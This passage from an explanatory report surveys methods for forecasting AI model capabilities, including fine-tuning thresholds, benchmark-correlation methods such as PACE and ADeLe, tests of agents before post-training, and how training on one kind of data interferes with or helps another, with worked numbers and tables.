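Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, apply a similar idea to coding agents. A model that has only been pretrained usually can't operate an agent's tools, so it scores near zero on SWE-bench Verified however good an agent it might become. The researchers took successful runs by stronger agents and reran the project's tests after every code change to find the first step that made the tests pass. They then measured the probability a pretrained model gave to the action at that step.

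Across ten models, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the same models' scores after post-training. HumanEval, which tests the writing of short programs, had a correlation of −0.39, so models that did better on it tended to rank lower after post-training. Averaging over every step of the run instead of using the decisive one gave 0.915, which suggests that most of the measure's predictive value doesn't depend on singling out that step. With only ten models, a few swaps in rank would change these figures noticeably. The method also ranks models that already exist, so a developer would still need a way to extrapolate to a larger one.

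### Fine-tuning small models to reveal an approaching capability

Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that after fine-tuning, a capability appears in weaker models than it otherwise would, and that with more examples it appears in even weaker ones. They used this pattern to predict how strong a model must be to show the capability without fine-tuning.

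They describe performance as flat until the pretraining loss L falls to some value E, and rising in a straight line after that:

performance = B + A × max(E − L, 0).

With D fine-tuning examples, the starting point follows

E = k(log D)^α + c,

where k, α and c are fitted constants. To make a forecast, they set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. For instance, suppose that α is 1, that the capability appears at a loss of 2.00 after fine-tuning on 8,000 examples, and that it appears at 1.94 after fine-tuning on 800. Each tenfold cut in examples lowers the threshold by 0.06, so with eight examples in a prompt the capability should appear at 1.82.

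The researchers fitted their formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked it on versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The tasks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. On all four, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one. They then left out the strongest checkpoints to measure how early they could have made a successful forecast. On MMLU, the first models to show the capability had used 4.3 times more compute than the strongest model in the fit. The figure was 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 times on CoLA and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA.

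A tolerance of 0.1 nats is large compared with these margins. If the irreducible loss is 1.70 and the reducible part falls as C^(−0.154), lowering the loss from 2.10 to 2.00 takes about 6.5 times as much compute. Many of the predictions were off by much less than 0.1 nats, but one that barely counted as a success could have been wrong by more than its whole lead time.

Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a difficult programming test on which every LLaMA 2 model scored below 0.2%. They predicted that the capability would appear at about 325 billion parameters if Meta kept scaling up on the same data, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion, so they could not check this. They caution that fine-tuning may be less effective for agents, which must combine many skills. They also do not know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability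 the model already has or speeds up its development.

Hinted scaling laws grew out of the same idea two years later. van Adrichem and colleagues describe the number of fine-tuning examples as another form of adjustable help, alongside hints and repeated attempts. They tested repeated attempts by counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeded. This usually improved on the standard curve but did worse than showing parts of a solution. Hints also take less compute than fine-tuning because the developer does not have to retrain each small model dozens of times. On GSM8K, fine-tuning predicted results at about 4 times the small models' compute, and hints at about 1,000 times. These figures are only loosely comparable because the fine-tuning study predicted where a capability starts, while the hint study predicted a score and used different models.

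### Larger models or later checkpoints?

The two-step method, the direct power law, hints and fine-tuning have all passed tests on models larger than the ones used to fit them. Learned predictors and proxy metrics have forecast scores only for later points in a training run already in progress, except that proxy metrics have also ranked datasets.

| Method | What it needs | Reported error | What it forecast | Largest target |
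|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step ladder | Small models with the same recipe, some above chance | Under 2 points on four tasks, about 4 on average over eight | Larger models, 80 and 200 times the compute | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOPs |
| Direct power law | Models at least 5 points above chance | 2 points on average | Larger models, up to 6.7 times the compute | About 4 × 10²² FLOPs |
| Hinted scaling law | Worked solutions, repeated runs, sometimes a teacher | 3 points on GSM8K, median of 4.3 over all families | Larger models, up to 1,000 times the compute in the GSM8K case | 10²³ FLOPs |
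| Learned predictor | First 20% of the target's own run | 2 points on average | Rest of the same run | 12 billion parameters |
| Proxy metrics | Expert solutions and early checkpoints | 2.4 points on average | Same run, 18 times further on | 7 billion parameters |
| Fine-tuning | Training examples and many short training runs | Threshold within 0.1 nats | Larger models, 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute | About 5 × 10²² FLOPs at the MMLU threshold |

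The largest training runs in 2025 used roughly 10²⁶ FLOPs. That is about 250 times the compute used for the biggest target model in the table, 1,000 times that for the largest Delphi model, and 2,000 times that for the MMLU threshold model.

Developers have made a few forecasts closer to the frontier. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval by fitting a power law to models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. The forecast was for the average over many problems, and OpenAI noted that performance on individual problems could get worse with scale even while the average improved smoothly. Snell's team points out that the smaller models could already do the task to some extent, which makes forecasting much easier. Meta used the two-step method for Llama 3, but only on ARC-Challenge.

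Hints and fine-tuning are the methods in the table designed for tasks that every existing model fails. Both require worked solutions or training examples first. A stronger model can often write these for mathematics, but for a capability that no model has yet, people would have to write and check them. For a long agent task, that could mean recording a complete successful attempt.

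## Do scores on simple tests predict success on complex tasks?

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, so a forecaster can often use short, cheap tests to estimate how well a model will perform as an agent. These estimates have been fairly accurate for models similar to the ones used to make them, but they are riskier for a new kind of model. Short tests also provide little evidence about some abilities that matter in long tasks, such as noticing and repairing a mistake.

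### Why scores rise and fall together

Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found strong positive correlations among 14 benchmarks across 39 models, and connected them to the psychologist Charles Spearman's early twentieth-century finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Spearman explained this by a general factor that he called g.

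Scores on different benchmarks correlate partly because the models were released at different times. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. A 2026 model will probably beat a 2023 model at both chess puzzles and translation, even if the two abilities are unrelated. This effect doesn't help a forecaster compare two models released in the same month.

When scores on different tests rise together, a few numbers can summarise many. Suppose three models score 30, 50 and 70 on one test and 35, 55 and 75 on another. Each model's second score is 5 points higher than its first, so one number per model is enough to reproduce all six scores. Real scores rarely fit such an exact pattern, so researchers use principal component analysis. It first finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model. Each later weighted sum is uncorrelated with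 the earlier ones and captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

Ruan and colleagues applied this to 77 pretrained models from 21 families and eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. The first dimension accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three for about 97%. The first dimension was roughly an average of all the test scores. The second gave more weight to mathematics and code, and the third mainly to programming.

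The number of dimensions depends on which models and tests go into the analysis. The ADeLe Team, who developed a rival approach, note that one earlier study found a single general factor in language models and another found three. They add that the analysis can't detect an ability that every model in the sample has, or that every model lacks, because it creates no differences between scores. For example, if all of today's models lose track of their goal after 1,000 steps, no analysis of their scores will contain a dimension for keeping track of it. The first model to gain that ability could then do far better on long tasks than a forecast based on its short-test scores would suggest.

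### Observational scaling laws

Ruan and colleagues use the three dimensions in place of training compute. If p is a model's score on a complex task, written as a fraction, and S₁, S₂ and S₃ are its positions on the dimensions, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The forecaster fits α and the β values to models that have already taken both kinds of test. If β₁ is 2, raising S₁ by 1 multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, which would raise a model's chance of success from 10% to 45%.

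Within each model family, the dimensions rise in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, but some families need much more compute than others to reach the same values. The formula assumes that families differ only in this way, so two models with the same three values should get the same score on the complex task, however they were trained. Forecasters can therefore pool dozens of models from different developers, including models such as GPT-4 whose training compute is secret.

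Ruan and colleagues tested the formula on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They set aside the best tenth of the models on each and fitted the formula to the rest. It accurately predicted the scores of GPT-4 on both collections and Claude 2 on AgentBench, even though the weaker models in the fit scored more than 10 points lower. HumanEval had a large weight in both forecasts. The formula did extrapolate to stronger models, but the test covered only two, both from 2023, and the weights may not hold for later ones. Among the ten newer models that Yu and colleagues studied, those with higher HumanEval scores tended to perform worse as agents after post-training.

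Broader evidence comes from tasks that Wei's team had called emergent. Ruan and colleagues used only models trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs to predict larger models' scores on unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They used a lower limit for two arithmetic tasks. The three dimensions gave much better forecasts than compute did. The researchers also registered their formulas in May 2024, and the forecasts remained accurate when they checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

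However, these forecasts use the new model's own scores on simple tests, so they can only be made after the model is trained. To forecast how an untrained model would do on a complex task, a developer would have to extend the trend for its model family to estimate the three dimensions from compute, then use the formula to predict performance on the task from those estimates. Errors in the first step would compound with errors in the second.

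### One scale for models and tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, go further and describe each model with one number. They use the usual S-curve, with capability in place of compute:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty (the capability at which a model scores 50%) and a is the steepness. The researchers fitted these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

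Models can be compared even if they haven't all taken the same tests. If models X and Y both took an easy test, and Y and Z both took a hard one, Y's scores link the two tests, so X can be compared with Z. The predictions depend only on the difference between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty, so the researchers had to choose a zero point for the scale. They chose the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a steepness of 3, GPT-4 would score 6% and GPT-5 61%.

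To test whether this number predicts success on longer tasks, Ho and colleagues compared it with METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. They fitted a straight line to a random 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same check was 62%. SWE-bench Verified is an agent benchmark, but predictions based on it were less accurate than predicting the average time horizon for every model.

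Combining many tests therefore seems to work better than a typical single test. But the check mostly tests interpolation, because a random split leaves weak and strong models on both sides. A high correlation on a logarithmic scale can also hide large errors. In the fitted line, each extra unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by 40, so an error of 0.2 units roughly doubles or halves the forecast.

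Epoch AI maintains an updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it fits to 59 benchmarks and reports for 264 models. Epoch AI adjusts scores for guessing and for known errors in a benchmark's answers, takes each model's best result across settings, and leaves out models with fewer than four scores. It also publishes curves that convert an index value into an expected score on each benchmark.

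These curves are useful for filling in missing scores, but they are weak evidence that simple tests predict complex ones. The inputs to the index include SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and METR's time horizons, so it already contains information about long tasks. A fair test would leave those results out, fit the index again and then predict them. (Whether equal gains in the index represent equal gains in ability is a separate question.)

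Predictions from a single capability score also have systematic errors. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which tests understanding of images as well as text, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Google's Gemini models scored higher. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses the term "Claudiness" for the main pattern in scores that general capability doesn't explain. Forecasts of coding agents based on general capability alone would consistently underrate some developers' models and overrate others.

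On very hard benchmarks, most models are still on the flat lower end of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Forecasts based on those estimates would then put the date when models solve these benchmarks too late.

### Choosing short problems that track agent scores

PACE, the method that Song and colleagues use to predict agent scores from short problems, selects those problems from a pool of about 44,000. To predict the agent score of one of the 14 models, it uses the other 13 as follows:

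1. For each short problem, measure how closely the 13 models' results match their order on the agent benchmark.
2. Measure how much the problem contributes to the main differences between models across the whole pool.
3. Choose some problems by the first measure alone and others by both measures together, 100 in all.
4. For each of the two groups, fit a weighted sum that turns results into an agent score, then combine the two predictions.

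With so few models, a problem can easily seem predictive by chance. If 13 models answered by tossing coins, there would be 8,192 possible patterns of right and wrong answers. About five of the 44,000 problems would match any given pattern, including the one that perfectly separates the better agents from the worse ones. PACE reduces this risk by evaluating each problem separately before fitting any weights. A standard method that chose problems and weights together had an average error of 0.5 points when fitted to all 14 models, but 5.7 points when predicting a model left out of the fit. PACE's error rose only from 2.9 to 3.8 points.

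Results for models left out of the fit varied across the four agent benchmarks. GAIA consists of questions that require web browsing and other tools, SWE-bench Multimodal adds images to software issues, and SWT-bench asks agents to write tests that expose a bug.

| Agent benchmark | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs of models ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
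| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

Ranking 84% of the 91 pairs correctly means getting about 14 wrong. This is good enough to choose which of several models to give a full agent test, especially since 25 problems work almost as well as 100 (an average error of 4.0 points).

SWE-bench Verified has the smallest error in the table but also the weakest correlation. The standard method's predictions were off by an average of 2.8 points, and their rank correlation with the real scores was 0.15. This is probably because the 14 models' scores are close together, so a forecast can have a small error without telling the better agents from the worse ones. For a developer choosing between two models, how well a forecast ranks them therefore matters more than its average error.

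Leaving out one model at a time is also an easier test than it sounds, because 11 of the 14 models have a close relative in the set. For example, the researchers still had GPT-5.2 Codex when they left out GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.5 when they left out Claude Opus 4.6. Leaving out all of one developer's models together would be a harder test, and would show how well PACE works on a model trained in an unfamiliar way, which is when forecasters most need help.

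The choice of problems is another reason to doubt predictions for new kinds of model. Of the 100 problems chosen to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, 63 came from two tests of visual understanding, although SWE-bench Verified involves only text. Song and colleagues explain that frontier models differ more on these problems than on ordinary coding problems, which most of them can already solve. Solving visual problems probably doesn't help an agent repair software, but it helps predict scores because the developers with the best coding agents also tend to have models that are good with images.

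This is an empirical law in Mill's sense, and it could fail. For example, if a developer put all its effort into code and none into images, PACE would underrate the resulting agent. A developer could also train a model on the 100 problems and raise its predicted score without making it a better agent. Song and colleagues suggest keeping the problems private or changing them regularly, and refitting PACE as new kinds of model appear. They caution that all their agent scores come from one scaffold, OpenHands, so the weights may not suit another.

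### Matching a task's demands to a model's abilities

ADeLe, introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), relies less on correlations between models. It has 18 scales for what a problem demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of social science, and understanding what other people believe. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. A language model rates each problem using written descriptions of the levels. A story about someone who doesn't know her marble has moved might rate 4 for understanding what other people believe and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

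The researchers rated the demands of 16,108 problems from 20 benchmarks and gave the problems to 15 models. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a new problem has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the problem's demand on the second scale exceeds its ability, and its high ability on the third scale doesn't help. In a weighted sum like the ones Ruan and Song use, by contrast, a strength in one area can always make up for a weakness in another.

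For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program that uses a problem's demands to estimate the model's chance of solving it. They measured accuracy with AUROC. If we randomly pick one problem that the model solved and one that it failed, AUROC is the probability that the program gave the solved one a higher chance. Random guessing would score 0.5, and so would a forecast that used only the model's average score, because it gives every problem the same chance.

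| Prediction | New problems from known tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe, average over 15 models | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| ADeLe, GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| ADeLe, o1 (a reasoning model) | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Language model fine-tuned to predict success, average | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The averages give more weight to the more accurate models. ADeLe outperforms the fine-tuned predictor only on unfamiliar problems, which is where forecasters need it to. The fall from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1 is a concern, since frontier developers now mostly build reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall partly to a shortage of problems hard enough for such models to fail.

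Because the scales are fixed, a model's ability profile doesn't change when other models come out, whereas adding models to a principal component analysis can change its dimensions. The profiles also help explain disagreements between tests. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), contradictory claims about whether AI can reason come from tests that require very different levels of the same abilities.

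No one has yet seriously tested ADeLe on agent tasks. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that only a few of their benchmarks involve agent-like behaviour, such as adapting decisions as a situation changes. Agent tasks may also be hard to rate in advance, because neither a person nor a model reading a software issue can be sure what problems will come up along the way. The scales do include "volume", which measures how much work a problem involves. Ten easy sums require no more mathematical skill than one, but a model that has to get all ten right has more chances to make a mistake. In a long agent task, these extra chances of error can matter more than the difficulty of any single step.

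### Long tasks and error recovery

Suppose a task has 50 steps, the model gets each one right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the model succeeds with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Now suppose it also notices and repairs four out of five mistakes. Only 1% of steps then leave lasting damage, and the chance of success is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. In general, if p is the chance of getting a step right, r the share of mistakes repaired and n the number of steps,

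chance of success = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ.

With p at 95%, the results are:

| Share of mistakes repaired | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 0.004% |
| Half | 28.2% | 0.6% |
| Four in five | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| Nine in ten | 77.8% | 36.7% |

A test of single steps measures p but not r, so all four of these models would score 95% on it.

A weighted sum fitted to short tasks will also give too little weight to recovery from mistakes. In a five-step task, repairing four out of five mistakes raises the chance of success from 77% to 95%, a gain of 18 percentage points. In a 50-step task, the same ability raises it by 53 points. So a forecaster who has measured recovery still needs to know how its effect grows with the length of the task.

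The average score on single steps can also lead us to underestimate success on long tasks. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right in half of its tasks and 91% in the other half, for an average of 95%. Without any repairs, it completes about 31% of 50-step tasks, because it finishes most of the easier ones. It would complete only 8% if it got 95% of steps right in every task. Both calculations simplify real tasks, where some mistakes do no harm and a misunderstanding at the start can spoil every later step. A model also has to notice a mistake before it can repair it, so it may recover well when a failed test reveals the problem but poorly when nothing does.

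Existing simple benchmarks rarely test whether a model can recover from mistakes. By Song and colleagues' classification, only two of PACE's 19 source benchmarks do. Of the 100 problems chosen to predict scores on each agent benchmark, three involved error recovery for GAIA, three for SWE-bench Verified and two for SWE-bench Multimodal. PACE can still predict agent scores as long as models that are good at the chosen problems are also good at recovering from mistakes, but it would miss the gains from a training method that improved only recovery.

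### Testing agents before post-training

Developers can also run agent tasks on models that have only been pretrained. Such models usually can't follow the instructions of an ordinary scaffold, so Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, have the model continue a log of an agent's thoughts, commands and results. In this method, called ASAP, the log begins with three steps from another model's attempt, which the researchers check to make sure they don't reveal the solution. The model writes the next thought and command, the software runs the command and adds the result to the log, and this repeats for up to 30 steps. If the model submits its work without changing any code, or keeps repeating a command, it gets one hint.

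The researchers used ASAP to track one of their own models, with 30 billion parameters, through five stages of pretraining. At each point, the model made eight attempts at every task in SWE-bench Verified. Its success rate rose from 10.15% at the end of the second stage to 27.30% at the end of the third. The third stage was the first to include text resembling records of agents at work, and it also increased the length of text used in training from about 8,000 tokens to 32,000. Because these changes happened together, we can't tell how much each contributed to the increase.

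Qin and colleagues compared the agent results with the model's average score on conventional tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code. They report this comparison for the last third of each of the first four stages:

| Stage | Change in agent success (points) | Change in conventional score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General text | +2.23 | +0.25 |
| 2. Higher-quality text, questions and answers | +0.73 | +2.31 |
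| 3. Agent-like data, longer text | +4.35 | +0.09 |
| 4. More agent-like data, still longer text | +1.10 | −0.13 |

A developer who looked only at the conventional average would have expected a much larger gain in agent success in stage 2 than the model achieved. In the last third of stage 3, they would have thought that training had almost stopped helping. However, about three quarters of the agent gain in stage 3 came before then, outside this comparison. The conventional score also averages many different tests, some of which may have changed more than the average did. A set of problems chosen by PACE's method might have tracked the agent results better.

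In the agent's logs, 97% of the model's tool commands were valid by the end of stage 2, but only 36% of its attempts produced a code change that could be applied to the project. By the end of stage 3, 64% of attempts did, and the model was testing its own changes much more often. The model would have scored near the maximum on a simple test of writing valid commands before most of its improvement on complete tasks.

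Qin and colleagues also compared two pretrained models with their post-trained versions, and recovery after a failed test was one of the clearest differences. The pretrained Qwen3.5-35B made another valid edit after a failed test 32% of the time, compared with 64% for the post-trained version. For MiMo-V2.5, the figures were 28% and 57%. The pretrained and post-trained versions used different scaffolds, so post-training may not account for the whole difference.

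The same comparison suggests that a pretrained model's score may be a poor predictor of how well the finished agent will do. Before post-training, Qwen solved 34% of SWE-bench Verified and MiMo solved 38%. Afterwards, Qwen solved 49% and MiMo 74%. One reason may be that the pretrained MiMo often explored the code without changing it. It submitted no change in 35% of its attempts, compared with 2% after post-training. When Qin and colleagues gave four pretrained models the same brief post-training, their ranking stayed the same, but the gap between the best and the worst shrank from 27 points to 19.

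Scores also depend on the test setup. On 100 of the software tasks, the pretrained Qwen3.5-35B solved 33% when the log used ordinary text with simple tags around the commands, and 4% when everything had to be in JSON, a strict data format. On the full benchmark, the smaller Qwen3.5-9B solved 22% with one scaffold and 33% with another. A forecast of agent performance should therefore specify the scaffold, and the difference in scores between scaffolds can be several times larger than PACE's average error.

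## How do capabilities interfere with one another?

Most forecasts assume that each capability, or each kind of training data, contributes the same amount regardless of what else is present. The interaction between two causes is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects, which is zero when the effects simply add.

Suppose a model scores 10% on a chemistry test. Training it on chemistry raises the score to 50%, training it on law leaves the score at 10%, and training it on both gives 42%. The interaction is −8 points, because learning law costs the model 8 points of what it would otherwise have gained in chemistry. A negative interaction is interference and a positive one is transfer. (For loss, where lower is better, the signs are reversed.)

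Researchers often use "interference" for any harmful effect, even one that stays the same whatever else the model has learned. A forecaster can subtract such a constant effect.

Capabilities can interfere with one another during pretraining, during post-training and when someone uses the model. Larger models show less interference during pretraining, but the evidence on the other two stages is more mixed.

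### Rare tasks in pretraining

A small model may fail to learn a task because more common tasks use up its capacity. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, analysed this competition in a simple network that learns a mixture of tasks. Each task has several features, the patterns that the network has to represent, and each feature has a strength, which is how much of the task's loss it removes. The network's width, N, is the number of features it can hold. They proved that the lowest total loss comes from keeping the N features with the highest value of

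frequency of the task × strength of the feature.

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the training data and a rare task makes up 5%, and each has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. If a feature's value is its strength multiplied by its task's share of the data, the common task's first five features have values of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038. The rare task's first feature has a value of 0.05, so it ranks fifth overall.

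| Width | Total loss | Loss on common task | Loss on rare task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 1.64 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 1.64 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.39 |

A forecaster who tested widths 1 to 4 would see the total loss fall steadily but would see no progress on the rare task. The drop in total loss at width 5 is slightly smaller than the one before it, so the total doesn't show that a new ability has appeared. A smoother scoring rule would not help, because the loss on the rare task is itself flat until width 5.

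The small networks could learn the rare task if they trained on it alone. At width 4, such a network would remove 87% of the task's loss, but one trained on the mixture removes none, an interaction of −87 percentage points. The interaction shrinks to −28 points at width 5 and −18 at width 10. Raising the rare task's share of the data from 5% to 11% would also help, because its first feature would then enter at width 3. Huang and colleagues suggest that showing a model more examples of a task may be a more efficient way to teach the task than making the model larger.

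The researchers tested the ranking rule by training networks on 32 tasks, and the losses matched the prediction. Training for up to ten times longer did not improve the result. Once a wide network has learned the common tasks, they hardly change it, so what it learns from a rare example survives until the next one. In a narrow network, the common tasks are still competing for space and overwrite the rare one. When the researchers withheld the rare task for 1,280 steps at a time and then supplied all the missed examples at once, narrow networks learned a little from each batch and lost it before the next, while wide networks kept more and built on it.

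### Rare tasks in real language models

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, with examples of two artificial tasks inserted. One task was to compare two tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Each task had 10,000 possible examples, and they kept half for testing. They varied how often the task examples appeared, from about 1,000 in every training batch to one in every ten batches.

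Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks. They also did well on the test examples, so they had learned the pattern rather than just memorising answers. Inserting 100 examples of a task every 100 batches left a higher loss on it than inserting one in every batch, although the total number was the same.

To look for interference directly, the researchers examined gradients, the directions in which training moves a model's parameters. They selected the neurons most involved in the comparison task and measured how closely the gradient from ordinary text lined up with the direction that would improve the task, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The average was 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with large swings from batch to batch, and almost exactly 0 in the 1-billion-parameter model. Training on ordinary text therefore kept disturbing the neurons that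 the small model needed for the task, but barely disturbed those in the larger model. The small models' failure to retain the task is stronger evidence of interference, because a positive average does not show that each of these movements did harm.

The theory covers a much simpler network than a language model, and the experiments use models far smaller than those at the frontier. Huang and colleagues also present competition as one of several explanations, since larger models can also represent more complicated functions and learn more from each example. Nobody knows the frequency or feature strengths of a real capability, such as finding software vulnerabilities, so a forecaster cannot yet calculate the model size at which it will appear.

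### Scaling laws with an interaction term

Researchers can measure an interaction at several model sizes and fit a curve to it, just as they do for loss. An early example is Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, who trained models on pairs of data types such as speech and text. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, split equally between the two types, they wrote

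joint loss = average of the two separate losses − C + A/N^α + B/D^β.

C is the benefit of training on both types, and the last two terms are the loss added by competition, which shrinks with scale. Suppose D is very large, C is 0.10, and competition adds 0.20 at 1 billion parameters, an amount that halves with each tenfold increase in model size. Training on both types then raises the loss by 0.10 at 1 billion parameters, makes no difference at 10 billion and lowers it by 0.05 at 100 billion.

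Aghajanyan and colleagues used models of up to 6.7 billion parameters to predict that speech and text would stop interfering with each other at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, and it did better than separate speech and text models. This result covers only one pair of data types and one large run, but it shows that forecasters can sometimes predict a change from interference to transfer. Some later work is harder to interpret. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that several studies added text-only data to matched images and text. This reduced the share of matched data and increased the total amount of data, so the two effects cannot be separated.

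For languages, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. When K languages get equal shares of the training text, they model the loss on each one as

L = L∞ + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β,

where D is the amount of text per language. The positive exponent means that more languages require a larger model. The negative one means that each language needs less text of its own, because the model learns something useful from the others. To serve four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them, a developer would need 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total, or 32% less per language.

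Forecasts of how well a multilingual model will handle one language can be much less accurate if they ignore its training text in other languages. Longpre and colleagues fitted several laws to smaller multilingual models and tested them on the largest. They scored each law by R², the share of the variation it explains. A negative R² means the law predicts worse than always guessing the average. Hoffmann's formula, using only the text in the target language, scored −0.99. A version of their own law that also counted text in other languages scored 0.89. For mixtures of languages not used to fit the law, R² rose from 0.66 to 0.82 when they gave separate weights to the languages that most often appeared alongside the target.

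These weights matter because transfer depends on the pair of languages. Languages that share a script help each other more, or interfere less, than languages that don't. *Interference Matrix* (2025) also found, across 83 languages, that interference is more closely related to script than to language family, although it studied a different type of network. In both studies, the effect of one language on another can differ from the reverse effect.

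*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest law of this kind, which covers text, images and audio together and was fitted to 268 experiments with mixture-of-experts models. The law separates competition for capacity from the effect of one kind of data on how much the model learns from another. A type of data that makes up 10% of the mixture gets the benefit of 66% of the model's parameters if it is text, 47% if it is images and only 19% if it is audio. Images also reduce what the model learns from audio, but audio has no clear effect on what it learns from images.

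Whether text helps with images depends on the task. Khandelwal and colleagues found that text interferes with images overall. When they separated understanding images from generating them, they found that text improved understanding but worsened generation. A single estimate of how text and images interact would hide both effects.

The law predicted eight of nine losses in three new runs to within 2.6%, including those of a larger model. The exception came from a model trained first on text alone and then mostly on images and audio. Its text loss rose sharply and did not settle. The law had no term for the order of the training data.

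### When does one kind of data help another?

Developers have long suspected that training on code helps models with mathematics. In *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) looked for such effects in 52 existing models with known training data. They sorted the data into eight domains, such as code, mathematics and books, and estimated how each domain affects scores on each of 11 benchmarks. They then added a term for each pair of domains.

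On HumanEval, a law that used only model size and the total amount of text had an R² of 0.41, and adding the separate effect of each domain raised it to 0.92. Code and mathematics each improved scores on programming tests. Code interacted positively with both mathematics and science, and mathematics interacted negatively with books, but including all the interactions between pairs of domains raised the median R² across benchmarks only from 0.906 to 0.912. In this sample, a developer could therefore predict most of a data mixture's effect from the separate effects of its domains.

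The comparison can't establish causes, because models with more code in their training data may also differ in other ways. So Hamidieh and colleagues trained new models, of 30 and 150 million parameters, on the mixtures their law predicted would be best and worst for three benchmarks. The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst every time, though at 30 million parameters it did worse than an equal mixture on a test of following instructions. They chose these mixtures using only the separate effects, so the experiment did not test the interactions.

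### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning on maths problems, a model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, found that this can make the model worse at other problems. They trained several models on about 40,000 problems and measured each model's accuracy on a single attempt and its coverage, the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts.

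Accuracy on a single attempt improved on every test. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model went from 60% to 80% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Coverage mostly fell:

| Test | 1.5B model, before | 1.5B model, after | 7B model, before | 7B model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 75.9% | 67.8% | 81.8% | 84.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.8% | 64.1% | 67.6% | 58.6% |
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 95.0% | 96.0% | 92.8% |
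| Minerva | 70.7% | 65.1% | 66.9% | 60.7% |

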